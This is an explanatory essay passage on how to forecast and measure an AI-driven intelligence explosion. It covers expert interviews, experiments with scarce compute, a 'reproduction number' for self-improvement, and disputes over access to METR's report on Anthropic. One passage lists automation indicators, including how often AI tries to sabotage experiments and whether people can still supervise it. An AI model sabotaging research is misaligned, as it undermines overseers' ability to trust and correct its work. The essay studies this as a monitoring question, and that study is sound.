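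Many forecasts also rest on beliefs that technical knowledge can't settle. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mainly about how technology develops over long periods. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off but argues that the next one always takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't help much in judging that claim. Fisher and Severini conclude that the debate needs a broader idea of who counts as an expert.

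In 1909, the historian Henry Adams reasoned from the growth of coal extraction that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Other bold forecasts can't be checked yet. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that around 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted AGI for the late 2020s.

### Insiders and academics

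Interviews can show why people hold their views, which a survey can't. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

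The same interviews could support very different headlines. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth. A later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), reports that 12 of the 21 who gave a clear view expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Most of those who doubted that self-improvement was near thought that AI still needed a breakthrough, for instance in creativity or in telling good ideas from bad ones.

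The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles. Field's interviewees offered three explanations:

- People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies.
- Company researchers have watched models beat expectations from close up.
- Companies answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate.

Only the second explanation makes insiders' confidence good evidence. If believers join the companies and sceptics stay away, the companies will be full of believers even if their belief is wrong.

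Academics have pressures of their own. One interviewee said that raising the subject at a university risks getting you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned losing funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem uninformed. Academics also remember decades of broken promises about AI. That is a better reason for doubt, but it applies to the whole field's forecasts more than to any particular measurement.

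This divide may be smaller than the interviews suggest. Of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, only 25 took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals in a much larger panel. However, the industry group includes many people who don't work at leading AI companies and have never seen their unreleased models.

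Access to private information seems to have helped insiders judge the current pace of progress. Greenblatt expected a small speed-up in 2026, and METR's own team didn't expect a substantial one. But Mowshowitz points out that people at the companies had been saying for some time that their private information pointed to very fast progress, and METR's assessment then largely supported these insiders. This is a good reason to take insiders seriously about what is already happening in their companies, but a weaker reason to trust their forecasts, because their private data only covers progress so far.

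Statements against the speaker's own interest usually deserve more weight, and some insiders have made them. According to Field, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement warning that these companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. People who hold shares in a company don't usually ask for ways to slow it down. But warning that a product may soon be dangerously powerful also advertises it, so the statement is not purely against the signatories' interest.

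Worry about AI extends beyond the companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But someone could favour this because of cyberattacks or job losses without expecting an intelligence explosion, so the result isn't a forecast of one.

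### When agreement counts

A thousand experts who agree are only as convincing as the number of separate reasons behind their view. If everyone's errors have the same size and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of N opinions is as accurate as this many independent ones:

independent opinions = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

| People asked | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
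| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| 339 | 339 | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

If experts' errors are even slightly correlated, a survey of thousands may be worth no more than ten independent opinions. Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but it is surely well above zero. Experts, superforecasters and the public all tended to underestimate recent progress, which would be unlikely if their errors were independent.

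The interviews suggest one source of the correlation between experts' views. When Field asked which milestones would show that self-improving AI was near, interviewees repeatedly cited METR's time horizons. One company researcher said that if the trend was right, "you can put it on a calendar". Ten forecasts that reach the same year by extending METR's trend count as one piece of evidence, and all ten will be wrong if the trend changes.

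Agreement between experts is more convincing when they used different information. A METR researcher who examines Anthropic's internal data, an economist who estimates the returns to research and an engineer who sees which experiments fail could all be wrong, but probably not for the same reason. Knowing how people reached their answers also helps. Written explanations in LEAP show that forecasters with similar numbers often disagree deeply about the reasons. They are therefore less likely to have all copied one argument, but it also means some of them reached a similar number by mistake.

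Experts can also disagree when they have the same facts. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes two interpretations of the growing use of AI in AI research. Some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The participants disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were, but the report still treats those scenarios as a possible source of "major strategic surprise".

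Experts are probably most reliable on questions that their daily work has already answered many times. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, five AI researchers described how they spend their time. The main constraint on a small experiment is usually the time it takes to write the code, and researchers fix most bugs at small scale before attempting larger runs. AI that writes code quickly should therefore greatly speed up small experiments. The researchers were much less sure whether many small experiments could replace a large one.

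## Which measurements and experiments would decide between the rival views?

AI researchers can see in their daily work that AI speeds up small experiments, but they don't know whether many small experiments could replace a large one. A company could test this, and researchers have proposed several experiments of this kind. They have also proposed figures that companies could publish and thresholds that both sides could agree on beforehand. Most of these proposals are expensive or need data that only the companies have.

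### Experiments with scarce compute

An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires researchers to keep finding better methods without getting more compute for experiments. To test whether they can, a company could divide its researchers into groups at random, give each group a different amount of compute, and compare how much each group improves a training method in a few months. Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most compute to their best people and most promising projects, so estimates from ordinary records exaggerate the effect of compute.

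Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising the amount of labour too, but this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents instead of people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

We could learn more from some of these versions than from others. The table gives a team's expected output as a multiple of its normal output, assuming that labour and compute are equally important at the start.

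| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | A tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 0.46 |

In the last three rows, doubling the staff raises output by between 33% and 47%, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell those rows apart. A survey about doubling could therefore detect only a severe bottleneck. Asking about cutting compute to a tenth separates the possibilities much better. If teams kept almost half of their output, that would be good evidence that scarce compute won't prevent an explosion. Keeping less than a fifth would be good evidence that it will.

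A short experiment could make compute look less important than it is, because a team can rely for a few months on ideas from earlier, larger experiments. It could also make compute look more important than it is, because researchers who are used to having plenty may need time to learn to work with little.

The company would then have to check whether the improvements still work in large training runs. It could retest each one with ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much compute. If most of the gains remained, small experiments could replace many large ones. University researchers could run the early stages, but only a leading company has enough compute for the last stage.

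Another experiment would measure how much progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with an old and a new method, each on an old and a new dataset, and compare the four results. If the new data produced most of the improvement, an intelligence explosion would be less likely, because AI that designs better algorithms would be improving the smaller source of progress. This evidence against an explosion would be weaker if AI could also produce the better data.

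### Figures that companies could publish

Companies could provide some useful figures without running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them above all to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how much AI contributes to research (for example, its share of technical advances), and how they divide research spending among people, data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

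These figures could reverse the conclusion that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in mid-2026. The estimated research gain of 9% per ECI point is below the threshold of 15% that applies if efficiency and research effort both triple every year. But Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining to tenfold for all methods together. If tenfold is right, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% gain exceeds it.

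Spending data could move the threshold the other way. Total research effort grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by how much the company spends on each. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what companies spend on running AI for research. If this spending is 10% of the research budget, and the compute it buys grows 100-fold in a year while every other input triples, total effort grows 4.3-fold. If efficiency still only triples, the threshold rises to about 20%.

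AI's share of technical advances is harder to interpret, because someone has to decide who made each advance. If a person chooses the problem, an agent finds the solution and another person notices that it matters, a company could credit either the AI or the people. A hundred small speed-ups may also be worth less than one new training method.

The research gain from a better model is the most important unknown, and Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial to measure it. A company could give half of its research teams a new model for some weeks while the others kept the previous one. Everyone would still have AI, which would avoid the main problem with METR's second trial, that many developers didn't want to work without it. A new model that scored five ECI points higher would have to double research productivity to reach the threshold of 15% per point. At 9% per point, it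 would raise productivity only about 1.5-fold. A trial should detect a difference of that size if the company has a good measure of research output, which may be the hardest part.

### The reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* combines measurements like these into a single "reproduction number". The idea resembles the one in epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other. The formula is:

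R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ (chi) is the share of this gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next model. σ (sigma) is how much harder each improvement makes the next one to find. The effects of small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

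For example, suppose one step of progress could make researchers 20% more productive but also makes further progress 10% harder. If 60% of the gain reaches the next model, R is 0.6 × 20 / 10, or 1.2. If slow code review reduces that share to 40%, R falls to 0.8. Two companies with the same model could therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold.

This condition is closely related to the one in Cunningham and colleagues' model, where a 9% gain against a 15% threshold corresponds to an R of about 0.6.

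Self-amplification can begin long before anyone sees progress accelerate. Suppose R is 1.1, research gets about 20% harder each year, and an improvement takes six months to make later research more productive. By the paper's equation, the effect of an extra improvement then grows by less than 2% a year, which no benchmark could detect. Faster research would make this growth easier to detect, but with the same R and delay, it can never exceed about 20% a year.

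Fast progress can also occur without self-amplification. A company that buys more chips or hires more people moves faster, but in the paper's basic model this leaves R unchanged. In one simulation, R stays below 1, yet AI's help still brings superintelligence forward from 96 years away to 74. The date is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the simulation's inputs.

The slope of a benchmark chart is a poor test of whether AI progress is speeding up further progress. A better test is to measure, over several generations of AI systems, whether each gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger one. Even reliable evidence of this wouldn't show how far the process would go, because the ratio of each gain to the one before it falls as the remaining improvements get harder to find.

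Measuring one company may not be enough either. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gets another 0.4 from using the other's. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

### Signs that AI is doing the research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Many of them concern whether people can still supervise the work, such as how often AI tries to sabotage experiments. Others bear more directly on an explosion:

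| Indicator | Possible sign of automation | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute's share of research spending | It rises | Training runs are getting bigger |
| Number of human researchers | It falls | The company is short of money |
| Share of compute that runs AI inside the company | It rises | Staff are using AI for work of little value |
| AI alone, compared with people using AI | AI alone does better | The tasks are unusually tidy |
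| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | It falls faster | People have found a better method |

The right-hand column shows why Chan and colleagues recommend using the indicators together. If a company employed fewer researchers, spent more on running AI and improved its efficiency faster than before, automation would be by far the simplest explanation. Chan and colleagues expect companies to be able to report the first three indicators fairly easily, but warn that companies with weak results on tests of AI research ability might omit those results or report them selectively.

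Most of these indicators measure how much of the research AI does. They are good evidence for the first step in the argument for an explosion, but people who expect steady progress may also expect AI to do more of the work. Only the last indicator measures the pace of progress directly, and it would have to keep improving with constant staff and compute to show that the acceleration was self-sustaining.

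### Thresholds fixed in advance

A measurement does less to settle the disagreement if people decide what it means after seeing it. Someone who expects an explosion can explain a slow year by saying that AI hasn't reached the threshold yet, and someone who doesn't can explain a fast year as a temporary spurt. Either explanation may be true. But if a person would have held the same view whatever happened, the observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 for them, which means it isn't evidence either way. If both sides write down the test beforehand, they have to say which result would count against them.

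It also prevents people from choosing whichever analysis supports their view. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to analyse the data, and each has a 10% chance of showing an acceleration when there is none. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will show a false acceleration.

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a test of this kind. It is met if the pace of progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. A test of pace has an advantage over Anthropic's earlier argument that its model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) objected in May that this argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

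Cotra and Anthropic disagree about whether the company has already met the threshold. METR's estimate of 1.9 can't settle this, because its confidence interval includes values well below and well above two. Brinsa reports that when Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below two, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September.

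The choice of baseline matters as much as the noise. Anthropic released its programming agent in the middle of METR's baseline period. If AI was already speeding up progress by then, the baseline is too fast and the true speed-up is larger than measured. If progress was unusually fast for some sustained stretch of the period, the threshold requires a comparison with that stretch, and the speed-up is smaller. Setting the threshold at a factor of two in advance prevents only some disputes. A better test would also specify the index, the dates, the models and how certain the result has to be.

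The second condition is easier to meet because AI only has to be a plausible cause. Even METR's very uncertain guess that AI caused most of the acceleration satisfies it. Meeting both conditions would be good evidence that AI has accelerated research, but a pace that doubled once and then held steady would also meet them.

The table lists other observations on which the two sides could commit to predictions now. The predictions are simplified, because people on each side disagree with one another.

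| Possible observation | If an explosion is coming | If progress stays fast but steady | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI scores in 2027 | Keep rising | Keep rising | Weak |
| AI's share of the code at leading companies | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | Weak |
| AI alone against people using AI, on open-ended research | AI alone soon does as well | People still add a lot | Fairly weak |
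| Small-scale improvements, retested in large training runs | Most keep their value | Most lose much of it | Fairly weak |
| Output of teams with a tenth of the compute | Falls by about half | Falls by more than four-fifths | Fairly strong |
| Anthropic's pace in late 2027, if staff and compute grow as before | Far above twice the old rate | About twice the old rate, or less | Fairly strong |
| Research gain per ECI point in a randomised trial | Rises above the threshold | Stays below it | Strong |
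| Doubling time of efficiency with constant staff and compute | Shrinks over several generations | Stays the same or grows | Strong |

Some of these results would be more informative in one direction than the other. If teams with little compute achieved almost nothing, an explosion driven by software alone would be very unlikely, whereas success would remove only one of several obstacles to it. The last observation would be the most decisive, but no company is likely to freeze its staff and chips for a year, so researchers will have to estimate how much added staff and chips contributed and subtract it, which requires the spending figures.

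Some forecasts already have dates. Cotra writes that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, which means by November 2027. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of 2027. If Claude still led only about a quarter of the work in late 2027, these extrapolations would be wrong, but an explosion could still come later.

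### Who gets to see the evidence

Most of these tests depend on information that companies keep private. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about the technology and its risks have come from the AI companies. METR's assessment was an exception, but it was heavily redacted.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on November 27. The company refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and said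 Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) wrote that these concerns were a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by December 11. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

Anthropic's reason for secrecy is serious if the missing pages describe training methods, since publishing those could speed up AI progress. It is much less convincing for summary figures. A competitor would learn little about training a better model from the share of Anthropic's budget spent on running agents, or from the research gain per ECI point.

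Confidential access would let the committee check whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, if it had technical help. But researchers who disagree with METR still couldn't test their own explanations on the data. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up systems for confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Totals would hide an acceleration at a single company, but they could reveal an acceleration that depends on companies using each other's improvements.
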